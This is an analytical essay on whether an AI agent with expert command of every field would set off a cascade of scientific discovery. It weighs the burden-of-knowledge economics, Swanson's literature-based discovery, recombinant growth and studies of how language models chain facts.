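# Would an AI agent with expert command of every field set off a cascade of discovery?

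## What does the scenario claim, and what does it assume?

A human-complete agent is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues goals on its own and has expert command of every field humans have mastered. In the scenario, one such agent works on open problems, freely applies knowledge from one field to another, and so sets off a series of scientific and technological discoveries rapid enough to change civilisation.

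Suppose someone asks the agent for an implant that releases a drug for ten years. As a chemist, it picks a polymer that breaks down slowly. As an engineer, it works out whether the polymer will crack under repeated bending, and as a physician, it knows that scar tissue will wall off the device. As a mathematician, it solves the equations for how the drug seeps through the scar. At a university, those would be four people in different departments, and the chemist might never hear about the scar tissue. The agent can draw on all four bodies of knowledge for this and every other problem on its list. It could now make any discoveries that humanity has missed only because no one person knew enough.

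In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that a person can be an expert in one or two complex subjects, while an AI can already be an expert in all of them at once. Part of his evidence is that current systems can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. No person can do that, but it still falls short of what a working expert in that literature knows.

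### What the words mean

"Human complete" is not an established term. It echoes "AI-complete", an informal label for the hardest problems in AI, those that seem to require general intelligence. That label in turn borrows from "NP-complete", the computer science term for the hardest problems in a precisely defined class.

It is unclear who coined "human complete". The writer Venkatesh Rao believed he had, in Ribbonfarm's *Human-Complete Problems* (2016), which used it for the hardest problems of being human, such as earning a living. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, replied in the comments that the phrase had been current at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI laboratory in the 1980s, but he offered only his memory as evidence. Chapman had used it himself in 2013, in Meaningness' *Thinking about thinking*, to describe figuring things out in general, which he called "unboundedly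 difficult" and thought drew on every human intellectual faculty. Both men applied the phrase to problems, so applying it to an agent extends their usage. It is also a more modest use in one way, because the agent needs expert command of what people have mastered but does not need to make a living or get bored (another of Rao's conditions).

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and in the process learns to answer questions, write code and work through problems in words. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the results of each action to choose the next. Most agents today are built on a language model.

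Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. OpenAI defines it as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026). A system could meet that standard and still be a mediocre palaeontologist. The term "human-level" is even looser. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a user whose new system fails two tasks, and whose makers explain that it is only human-level and that most people would fail them too.

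The "full" AGI in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* is much closer to the human-complete agent. It performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The essay points out that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, and that only a large collection of top experts would have it between them. The important difference is that full AGI, by that definition, can also transfer its abilities to new domains. A human-complete agent has command of each field, but its definition should not settle in advance whether it can make the fields work together.

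The human-complete agent falls short of superintelligence, a word that the paper version of the same essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), reserves for systems that outperform the collective expertise of humanity. The agent starts with what the experts know and has no deeper insight than theirs. In practice the difference may be small, and AI Impacts (2014) expects the first human-level system to be superhuman already. AI Impacts also separates a system that matches people at any cost from one that matches them at human cost. The scenario needs something like the second kind, because an agent that cost as much to run as a large research institute would amount to one more institute with unusually broad knowledge.

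### Good's last invention

The idea descends from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out the condition that follows in the fuller text on Bookmate, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

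Good's argument does not apply directly to the human-complete agent, which only has to equal the best people in each field, whereas Good's machine far surpasses everyone. An agent that equals the best chip designers can improve chips about as well as they already do, perhaps faster if many copies run at once, but an explosion would not unquestionably follow. The feedback in Good's argument also runs through a single activity, the design of machines, while in the scenario it runs through science at large. For example, a new material makes a better detector possible, and the detector gives physicists data they could not get before.

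The scenario claims less than Good did, which makes it easier to defend. Economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in the Taipei Times (2026), objects that AGI would be the last invention only if it outperformed humans who were themselves using AGI, making people unnecessary even as partners. That seems a fair objection to Good, but it doesn't undermine the idea of accelerating discovery, which could happen with people still taking part.

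### Six assumptions

Six assumptions must be true, or true enough, for the agent to have the effects the scenario describes. Each can be judged separately, and most of the real disagreement is about particular ones.

1. *Mastery includes all the knowledge that matters.* The agent learns mostly from what people have recorded. Some of what experts have is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and know-how that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Frey's example is Henry Ford's car factories. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see them because the crucial know-how was in the sequencing, the tooling and the daily problem-solving on the shop floor, and no blueprint contained it. An enthusiast could answer that cameras and microphones would capture all this. Frey replies that people under surveillance would not share what they know so openly, and that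 European privacy law stands in the way. The legal point is the weaker of the two, since it bears on what European firms may record and leaves open whether a recording would be enough.

2. *The system can use knowledge from any field in any other.* This is cross-field transfer: solving a problem in one field with a fact, method or concept from another. Having the knowledge is not the same as noticing that it applies. A system might pass every examination in immunology and every examination in the mathematics of queues, and never see that the one bears on the other. There is a warning in the game of Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and machine superiority looked settled, yet in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the top programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. Problems that straddle two fields may be unfamiliar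 in a similar way. (A Go program has only ever seen Go, however, so it is a poor stand-in for a system that has read most of what people have written.)

3. *Divided knowledge is what now limits discovery.* Chapman tells a story from his own student research that could serve as the scenario in miniature. Dozens of researchers had worked on "classical planning", the problem of finding an order of actions that achieves several goals at once, and had built complicated programs that did not always work. Chapman happened to have taken advanced courses in mathematical logic. He recast the problem in a logic of necessity and possibility, and found a simple method that he could prove always worked. He calls this mostly dumb luck: probably none of his predecessors had the background, and anyone who had seen the connection could have solved the problem years earlier. But his story has a less convenient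 half. Even with the logic in his head, the solution took him a year of false starts. He and a colleague, Phil Agre, later decided that the problem as posed was unlike most situations in which people actually act, and they spent a couple of years watching people do things in order to find a better one. This is one man's recollection, and it cuts both ways. For the assumption to hold, missed connections must be common, and must hold science back more than a shortage of instruments, money or good questions does.

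4. *Tests of nature can keep pace with ideas.* A proof needs no laboratory, but a claim about a drug or an alloy does, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years plus the time to recruit patients. Frey describes discovery as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI speeds up early-stage medical research, the clinical trials are still there. They become the bottleneck, the step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

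5. *Discoveries speed up further discoveries.* To some degree nobody doubts this, since a better microscope is a discovery that leads to others. What matters is how strong the effect is. If the easier results in a field go first, the ones that remain are harder, and each discovery has to help by more than the difficulty has grown.

6. *Discoveries quickly become technologies in wide use.* A molecule that works in a dish changes nothing for patients until somebody manufactures it at scale and a regulator approves it, and Frey adds supply chains and trusted routines to the list of things that more intelligence does not automatically produce. A neighbouring claim comes from AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at a machine-learning conference: no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a claim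 about jobs, and new medicines may spread on a different schedule. The speaker also makes an exception that bears on assumption 5. His gradual picture of AI's effects holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for instance from AI systems that improve AI systems.

Even the most confident supporters acknowledge some of these gaps. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November 2026 that the remaining obstacle to models greatly surpassing people in every field is "no longer intelligence" but field-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, as TheWrap reported in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Know-how corresponds to assumption 1 and experimentation to assumption 4.

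Wang is optimistic because of how earlier gaps in what models could do closed, an argument that Raj lays out in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026). In December 2024, models began to solve the hardest problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition. Those problems took more ability than most engineers and business people need in their daily work, so Wang reasons that models were held back elsewhere by a lack of context, domain knowledge and practical execution. Two years of work on these produced strong systems for coding and cybersecurity. He expects the pattern to continue, and is encouraged by a claimed AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was still under scrutiny on 23 November.

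The inference is reasonable for fields that resemble coding, where a program can run and fail within seconds. It is much less secure for fields where results take a year. Wang and Frey list fairly similar things as missing, but Wang considers them routine work that remains to be done, while Frey thinks they were always the hard part.

### Three outcomes

"A rapid run of discovery" could mean three different things. In an invented example, a field produces 100 notable results a year, and another 1,000 are within reach of anyone who knows the right two subjects.

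In a one-off burst, the agent collects the 1,000 results within a couple of years, and then the field returns to 100 a year but stays ten years ahead of where it would have been. With a lasting higher pace, the field produces 300 results every year, so it gains two extra years' worth of progress each year. With a pace that keeps rising, the field produces 300 results in the first year, 330 in the second and 363 in the third, doubling its output about every seven years. Only this last outcome is a cascade, in which earlier discoveries make later ones come faster.

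Headline forecasts often don't distinguish between the three. The estimate that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade is compatible with any of them, as is the similar forecast for biology by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. To tell which one a forecast describes, one would have to know what happens after the decade ends.

The outcomes also differ in how much they need from each assumption:

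| Assumption | One-off burst | Lasting higher pace | Pace that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mastery includes the knowledge that matters | Only for the results in reach | Across most fields | Across most fields |
| 2. Knowledge transfers between fields | Between some fields | Between most fields | Between most fields |
| 3. Divided knowledge limits discovery | It has left a backlog | It is a continuing limit | It is a continuing limit |
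| 4. Tests keep pace with ideas | Only where results need new tests | At the higher pace | At an ever higher pace |
| 5. Discoveries speed up discoveries | Not needed | Enough to replace what the agent uses up | Enough to outrun growing difficulty |
| 6. Discoveries quickly reach wide use | Not needed for discovery itself | Mostly not needed for discovery itself | Needed where new tools drive the feedback |

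A burst of discovery requires few assumptions. It could happen in mathematics alone, without a laboratory, tacit knowledge of factories or any feedback, if there is a backlog of unnoticed connections and the agent can see them. A lasting increase in pace requires more, because the backlog runs out. After that, the agent depends on a steady supply of new facts, which in most sciences come from experiments.

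Discoveries can change how people live only if assumption 6 holds, whichever of the three outcomes occurs. The cascade also depends on it at an earlier stage, because a better detector speeds up physics only once somebody has built it and physicists have it in their laboratories. Slow manufacturing would therefore hold back the science as well as its benefits, except where discoveries speed up further discovery through ideas or software alone.

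## Does the division of knowledge among specialists hold discovery back?

The engineer Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed its architecture with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Jones (2008) uses this story to illustrate his view that inventions in general can still start with one person's inspiration but now take several people to carry out.

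A human-complete agent would have the combined expertise of Hoff, Mazor and Faggin. How much that would help depends on how often a discovery is held up because nobody has thought to call a specialist like Faggin.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones starts from the fact that knowledge can't be inherited the way a factory can. Every new scientist begins with none and learns at a limited speed, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation must learn more before reaching the frontier of a field. Economists call this growing amount of learning the burden of knowledge.

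An inventor can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing. Or she can learn a narrower part of the field, which gets her to the frontier sooner but makes her depend on colleagues who know the rest. If people do some of both, training should get longer, expertise narrower and teams larger.

Jones looked for all three changes in American patents granted up to 1999. Patents don't give dates of birth, so he wrote a program to search for inventors on a public-records website and found ages for about 56,000 of them.

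| Expected change | What Jones measured | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Age at first patent, among people who first appear between 25 and 35 | Up by 0.66 years per decade |
| Narrower expertise | Chance that an inventor working alone changes technical field between one patent and the next | Down by about 6% per decade |
| Larger teams | Inventors named on each patent | Up from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the 1990s |

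The growth in teams is the best supported of these findings, since it appears in all 36 technical categories Jones checked. Switching between fields fell in 34 of them, though the fall was statistically significant in only 20. The evidence on age is the weakest, because the inventors he could match were not a random sample and he found no upward trend among people who first patented at 35 or later.

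He also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge an invention builds on by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventions that build on more knowledge tend to come from larger teams, and inventors who work alone in such areas are less likely to switch fields. Drug patents name 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices name 1.41. The age at which inventors get their first patent hardly varies by field, and is about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including nuclear technology and furniture.

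This is odd if some fields take longer to learn than others. Jones explains it with a model in which people choose both their field and how much to study. The model represents the knowledge underlying each area of technology as a circle. For aircraft, the circle includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. An inventor learns an arc of the circle. A wider arc gives her more ideas but takes more study, and the same arc takes more study in a deep field than in a shallow one. To carry out any idea, though, a team must know the whole circle, so someone who knows a quarter of it needs three colleagues.

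People avoid fields with more to learn until the few who enter face so little competition that they earn as much as people in other fields. Once incomes are equal across fields, the amount of study that is worthwhile is also equal. In a field with more to learn, that amount of study covers a smaller share of the subject. People there therefore specialise more and work in larger teams, but they get their first patent at the same age as people in other fields.

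Jones then works out what this does to economic growth. With plain letters in place of his Greek ones, productivity grows at the steady rate

g = (1 − c) × n / (1 − f + b × k)

Here n is the rate at which the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows, and c measures how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The letter f is positive if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find and negative if the easy ones are running out. The letters b and k represent the burden of knowledge, where b is how strongly an inventor's output depends on the width of her arc and k is the percentage by which arcs narrow for each 1% rise in productivity.

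Take some invented values. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, nobody duplicates anything, f is 0, b is 0.5 and k is 1, then productivity grows by 1.33% a year. If arcs stopped narrowing, k would be 0 and growth would be 2%. There would also be an immediate gain from widening the arcs that people already have. With b at 0.5, an inventor who went from a quarter of the circle to all of it would have ideas at twice the rate. So lifting the burden gives a jump, followed by faster growth at a steady rate. In this model it does not make the growth rate climb year after year, and growth still depends on having more and more researchers. (The model is about people who study, work and die, so applying it to a machine is a stretch.)

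We cannot tell from growth figures alone whether progress is slowing because expertise is narrowing or because easy ideas are scarce. The terms f and b × k both appear in the equation's denominator, and Jones himself points out that the two problems affect growth in much the same way. The difference matters here because an agent that has learned everything would overcome narrow expertise but do nothing about a shortage of easy ideas.

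The fall in research productivity may have other causes. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money they receive, or that ideas face growing barriers to becoming products. Ekerdt and Wu, in work from 2024 that Noah Smith quotes on Noahpinion, blame much of the fall on the expansion of research. They estimate that drawing more people into the profession has lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. If they are right, AI could still help by supplying more and better researchers, but its breadth of knowledge would not be the reason.

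Jones's data on teams and field-switching favour his mechanism over these rival explanations, since poor institutions would not obviously make inventors specialise more narrowly. The data show that specialists increasingly need one another, but they give much less evidence of how many discoveries go unmade because the right specialists never meet.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

The classic example of specialists working in isolation from each other comes from medicine. In Raynaud's syndrome, the blood vessels in the fingers constrict in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was going through the titles of medical papers by hand. As *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts, he noticed that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together easily. In a separate set of papers, he noticed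 that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Anyone who read both sets of papers would have suspected that fish oil might help with Raynaud's, but no one had tested it.

Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Every piece of it was in print, but no one had published the conclusion. It also illustrates the scenario well, because *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes Swanson as a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training. He had to see both sets of papers, but he could connect them without being a great physiologist.

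A clinical test followed within three years. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), investigators gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling patients or doctors which. After six weeks, the median time before an attack began had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes among patients taking fish oil. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying disease, the investigators could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

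The trial gives Swanson's hypothesis modest support. It was small, and the difference between 5 in 11 and 1 in 9 only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. ConsumerLab, which reviews dietary supplements, also cites a 2016 observational study that found no link between fish oil in the diet and the frequency or length of attacks. The investigators had their own physiological reason for trying fish oil, its effect on blood vessels when the blood supply is short, so the trial doesn't show that Swanson's paper prompted anyone to run it.

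Swanson published another example in 1988, when he found eleven neglected connections between migraine and magnesium. A few earlier papers had suggested in passing that a lack of magnesium might play a part in migraine, but most scientists had ignored them. *The promise of connected science* quotes the science writer Michael Nielsen, who says that Swanson's evidence was much more suggestive than theirs and that trials soon confirmed the link.

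Swanson's two successes may not show that the medical literature is full of such discoveries. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, points out that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine himself, and wonders how much that personal motivation contributed. A patient reading everything about his own illness is not applying a general method, and Swanson's success may have owed a lot to picking questions he already understood.

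Researchers have since turned the method into software. A program looks for a term A (fish oil) and a term C (Raynaud's) that never occur in the same paper but that each occur with a third term B (thick blood). Some programs start with A and C and look for B, while others start with A alone and look for any C that might be interesting.

Nobody can give a success rate for this approach, because nobody has counted the failures. Lardos, Aghaebrahimian and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Literature-based Discovery for Natural Products Research*, found 57 publications with 91 "use cases", where a use case is a predicted relationship or a group of similar ones. Many were rediscoveries, because the researchers mainly wanted to check that their program could find what was already known in medicine. When a program produced many predictions, the publications tended to describe only the most likely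 ones.

The substances that come up most often are not very reassuring either. Lardos and colleagues list six natural products, or close derivatives, that appear in two or more of the publications. Four of them (curcumin, capsaicin, genistein and quercetin) belong to a class of compounds that chemists know for reacting in many kinds of laboratory tests without doing anything specific. Papers link such a substance to almost everything, so a program that looks for shared links will keep finding it. In one study, a program proposed curcumin for cystic fibrosis, although early clinical trials had been negative. Such compounds can still show a useful effect under the right test.

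Moreau is harsher and thinks the field is "built on sand". Developers usually test a new program by checking whether it can find Swanson's original discoveries, which they already know. The main alternative is to give the program everything published before some date and count how many later pairings of terms it predicts. But most pairings are not discoveries. For instance, Ebola virus and professional burnout occur together in the medical literature, and a program would get credit for predicting that pairing.

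*The promise of connected science* asks why, if so much is being missed, other people aren't mining the literature and making discoveries. One possible answer is that there were never many discoveries to find. Another is that the software was too crude to recognise them. This second answer has some support, since Swanson's own first program read only titles and many later ones merely count which words occur together. A system that understood the papers would be a much fairer test of how much undiscovered public knowledge there is. The history of text mining up to about 2022 cannot settle the question.

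### Do unusual combinations pay off?

Citation records allow a broader test than a handful of famous cases. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee, Benjamin Jones and colleagues, 2013) analysed 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. It paired up the journals in each paper's reference list and compared how often each pair occurs in science with how often it would occur by chance. A physics journal and a nursing journal, for example, would be an unusual pair.

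Papers were most likely to become hits, meaning the top 5% by citations, when they drew mostly on very conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones. About 9 in 100 of these papers became hits, compared with 5 in 100 overall. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional base did not have the same advantage. Teams were 37.7% more likely than solo authors to add unusual combinations to otherwise familiar work, as one would expect if teams exist partly to pool expertise.

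Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*, asked where unusual combinations come from. Using tens of millions of life science papers, physics papers and US patents, they built a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in new work. They counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising work was more likely to end up in the top 10% by citations. It came most often from scientists in one field who published a solution to a problem for readers in a distant field. Having a mixed background, or a team with mixed backgrounds, mattered less.

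This favors the scenario, because outsiders who bring a tool that a field's members lack are doing something close to what a human-complete agent could do continually, in every field. Chapman's case fits the same pattern. A logic course gave him a method for a planning problem that dozens of researchers had failed to solve.

However, citations measure attention, which a paper can attract by being useful, by being wrong in an interesting way, or by reaching two audiences instead of one. A pair of journals in a reference list is also a rough proxy for a combination of two ideas, since authors cite a lot of work they don't use.

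I worry more about the missing papers, which nobody can count. A physicist who spends two years on a biological problem and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing, so the record consists mostly of attempts that produced a result. Even among the kind of paper that did well in the 2013 study, 91 out of 100 did not become hits. The figures support the idea that unusual combinations can be valuable once somebody competent has judged them worth writing up, but they don't show that one picked from all possible combinations would be worth anything.

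### Forty-five thousand pairs

Fields can be combined in a very large number of ways. If science has 300 fields, there are 44,850 possible pairs and 4,455,100 possible groups of three. If an expert needs a week to look into each combination, about 860 people could get through all the pairs in a year, but the groups of three would take them about a century. The number is far larger if we count ideas instead of fields. With 1,000 ideas in each field, there are about 45 billion pairs of ideas.

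The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this arithmetic in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compares research to a plant-breeding station, which crosses existing varieties to get new ones and then crosses those. Research likewise makes new ideas by joining existing ones, a process called recombination. Because every successful cross can be a parent of further crosses, the number of possible combinations soon grows far beyond what any society could try. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by the supply of possible ideas.

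Jones cites Weitzman for the value of breadth, and it is true that someone who knows more can make more combinations. But Weitzman's other point, that there are too many combinations to check, matters more in this scenario. An agent with unlimited breadth would solve Jones's problem, the shortage of people who can see a combination, and immediately face Weitzman's.

How bad this is depends on how well the agent can tell good combinations from bad ones before anyone tests them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 of the 44,850 pairs, or about 45, contains something valuable. The agent reads up on every pair and flags 90% of the valuable ones, but also 5% of the worthless ones. Its list has about 40 good leads and 2,240 bad ones, so researchers have to test 57 leads for each success. If the agent flagged only 0.5% of the worthless pairs, the list would have 224 bad leads, and researchers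 would have to test fewer than 7 leads for each success.

The objection that most combinations are worthless is correct, but it doesn't rule out the scenario. It means that the agent must be shown to have good judgement as well as breadth, since the older software already had plenty of breadth. *SKiM-GPT*, which joins a search program of this kind to a language model, starts from the complaint that existing methods can run thousands of searches and find statistically significant associations, but generally have no structured way of evaluating whether those associations mean anything. It uses the language model to evaluate them. That seems the right use for the model, and a system with expert command of both fields ought to do this much better than one that counts words.

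### If one agent carried the whole burden

In October 2026 Smith argued on Noahpinion that AI "annihilates" the burden of knowledge because it can absorb an entire literature and reach the frontier extremely quickly. It can tell human scientists where the frontier is, and it can change direction more easily than they can. He also thinks much past innovation came from applying the insights of one field to another, and that with AI "essentially all research is now cross-disciplinary".

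The best evidence for this in Smith's writing is an everyday example. In comments that Smith added to an earlier post on Noahpinion, a theoretical physicist describes asking a language model whether a concept exists in other disciplines. The model lists the fields that have it and the name each one uses. Scientists waste a good deal of effort reinventing things under new names, and a system trained on the literature of every field can save them some of that effort even if it has no original ideas.

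In Smith's main example in the October post, which is more ambitious, OpenAI divided a large dataset among thousands of AI agents. The dataset records how disrupting genes affects different cells across the mouse brain. Each agent took one disruption, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's researchers estimate that comparable work would take people several months to a year. The agents reproduced findings that human analysts had made and added new leads. This convincingly shows that reading the literature no longer takes long, but it is weaker evidence that AI connects distant fields, because most of the work stays within brain biology. The result was a better list of experiments to run, and Weitzman's limit begins at that stage.

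Smith allows that some essential task may remain for people, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking, although he would bet against this lasting much longer.

A sceptic can reply that people already overcome narrow expertise by working in teams. Hoff and Mazor found Faggin, so they did not have to become chip designers. Jones's own figures show that inventors increasingly work in teams, and the 2013 citation study suggests that teams are rather good at bringing in unusual material. If teams already solve the problem, the agent merely solves it more efficiently.

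Making it easier for specialists to work across fields could still help discovery a lot. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists obstacles to cross-field teams, including clashing disciplinary cultures, incompatible methods, and the time and money that coordination takes. Qi, a physicist, makes a similar complaint in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026). Qi would start AI on the routine parts of research, and suggests that as it becomes more capable it could also translate concepts between fields, making such collaborations easier to start and sustain. Both papers are proposals for what AI could do, so they are better evidence that the obstacles exist than that AI would remove them.

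But teams have a more basic limit, which is that somebody has to know whom to invite. Hoff knew that he needed a chip designer. In 1985, no specialist in Raynaud's syndrome had any reason to think that she needed an expert on fish oil, so more funding for collaboration would not have brought the two together. Teams are good at filling the gaps their members notice, so an agent's biggest advantage over them would be in filling the gaps that nobody notices. Shi and Evans's finding that surprising work tends to come from visiting outsiders suggests that such gaps exist and are worth filling.

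It is less clear how many missed connections there are, and the sceptic's best point is that the known examples are a biased sample. People retell the stories of Swanson, Faggin and Chapman because the connections worked. Nobody tells the stories of connections that failed, and neither the text-mining literature nor the citation record corrects for their absence. I think specialisation has probably left a backlog of missed connections, given how little researchers in separate fields read of one another's work. There is much less support for the claim that this backlog holds science back more than anything else does.

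The value of clearing it will also vary a lot between fields. Another reader whom Smith quotes, Marian Kechlibar, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that went unproved for centuries. The proof rests on the mathematician Gerhard Frey's observation that if the theorem were false, one could construct a peculiar curve from a distant part of mathematics. Kechlibar calls such bridges rare and very productive, once somebody notices that they can be built. Andrew Wiles then had to do the hard work of completing the proof. An agent that knew all of mathematics could look for thousands of bridges like Frey's and attempt a proof from each, and a failed attempt would use only computing time. Testing Swanson's bridge, by contrast, took 32 patients, 12 capsules a day and 17 weeks, and the bridge held for some of the patients.

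## Can one AI system carry knowledge from field to field?

*Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking why language models, which had memorised almost all human knowledge, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in it. Swanson made a similar connection with fish oil.

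A system could fail at any of three steps. It has to store both facts, which for Raynaud's syndrome are that patients tend to have thick blood and that fish oil thins it. It has to use them together when somebody asks what might help a patient with Raynaud's. And it has to notice the connection when nobody has asked, perhaps while summarising a paper about fish. Examinations test the first step and, to some extent, the second. Patel was asking about the third, and an agent that couldn't do it would need someone else to think of every question first.

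Of the abilities an AI system would need, storing knowledge is the least in doubt. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) tracks scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. In 2025 the leading models often scored below 10%, and by June 2026 the best had passed 40%. They still score below human experts, so they haven't mastered every field, but the gap is closing quickly.

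### Replies to Patel

Tabarrok first answered the question in 2023 with a quip: "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By 2025 he was less sure, and Patel had told him that no one had offered a good answer. If the quip was right, the models could already use the knowledge they had stored, but too few people were asking them the right questions.

On his blog, Sean Goedecke blames a lack of "scaffolding", the ordinary software that feeds a model useful data and acts on its output. He also mentions the less hopeful possibility that training models to reproduce existing text word for word keeps them from producing new ideas.

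*LLM Daydreaming*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the most developed reply, which is that models lack people's ability to keep learning and to think in the background. A model stops learning when training ends, so it can't learn from what it worked out yesterday, and Gwern knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who ever produced a major new idea. A model also does nothing between requests, while people keep thinking about a problem after they turn to other things. That is how they come up with a clever retort hours too late or, once in a lifetime, a brilliant idea.

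Gwern's remedy is a program that imitates daydreaming. It picks two concepts at random from a store and prompts a language model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds results that score well to the store and can later pair them with other concepts. Gwern doubts that it would need to try groups of three, because if any two of the three make an idea worth keeping, the program can pair that idea with the third later.

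The method depends on the critic, since nearly all random pairs are worthless. Gwern relies on the fact that judging is usually easier than inventing, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. That may not hold for scientific hypotheses. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model judge ranked hypotheses less accurately than a score based on the model's confidence, and even that score was far from reliable.

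The program could also multiply the cost of running a model by up to 20, Gwern guesses. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight, though a research laboratory might. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) addresses the feedback part of the idea. It aims to make research agents learn from the hypotheses they develop and investigate, so that each investigation improves the next.

Patel's question, as he put it, is out of date because language models have since made discoveries in mathematics. DeBardeleben lists several results from 2026, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. But people chose the problems. For the largest batch of results, released in October 2026, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. These results are impressive evidence that a model can use its stored knowledge when asked, but much weaker evidence that it would notice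 a connection nobody had asked about.

### Two facts and one question

Researchers use "two-hop" questions, which need one fact to reach a second, to study how models combine facts. In the simplest kind, the model is given all the facts. Three sentences each give one person's birth year, and three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question asks for the birth year of one of the new people. The model has to find who was born in the same year as that person, then find the year. Guessing among the three years is right a third of the time.

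In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested this question on 64 models he had trained from scratch. The largest had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained on a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of good-quality web text. Almost none reliably beat guessing. The largest transformers, the standard design, were a partial exception and were right about half the time. They lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text accompanied the facts.

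Yet these same transformers scored above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A model can evidently store a lot of knowledge about many fields and still fail to combine the information in two short sentences. But these models were small, and they lacked the later training that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and reason. Allen-Zhu concludes that developers should put examples of reasoning into the training text early, because a finished model can be hard to teach.

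The human-complete agent would more often have to join facts that it learned at different times. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using made-up facts of the form "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". They taught a small transformer each fact individually, along with questions that chained some of the facts together, and then tested it on new chains. The model did well if the second fact in a new chain had also come second in a training chain. If it had learned that fact only in isolation, it stayed near chance however long it trained.

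Their explanation is based on the order in which the model's layers process a question. When a question needs two facts, the lower layers work out B correctly, and the upper layers then have to get from B to C. But when the model first learned that B leads to C, the lower layers had already found C, so the upper layers learned only to pass it on as the answer. The link from B to C is therefore stored in the lower layers, where the upper layers can't use it for the second step.

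If large models share this weakness, it matters for the scenario, because a new discovery might need a fact that nobody has ever used as a step towards anything else. The obvious fix is to run the information through the same layers twice, so that the second step can use any fact the first could. This "looped" design worked much better in Zhang and colleagues' made-up world.

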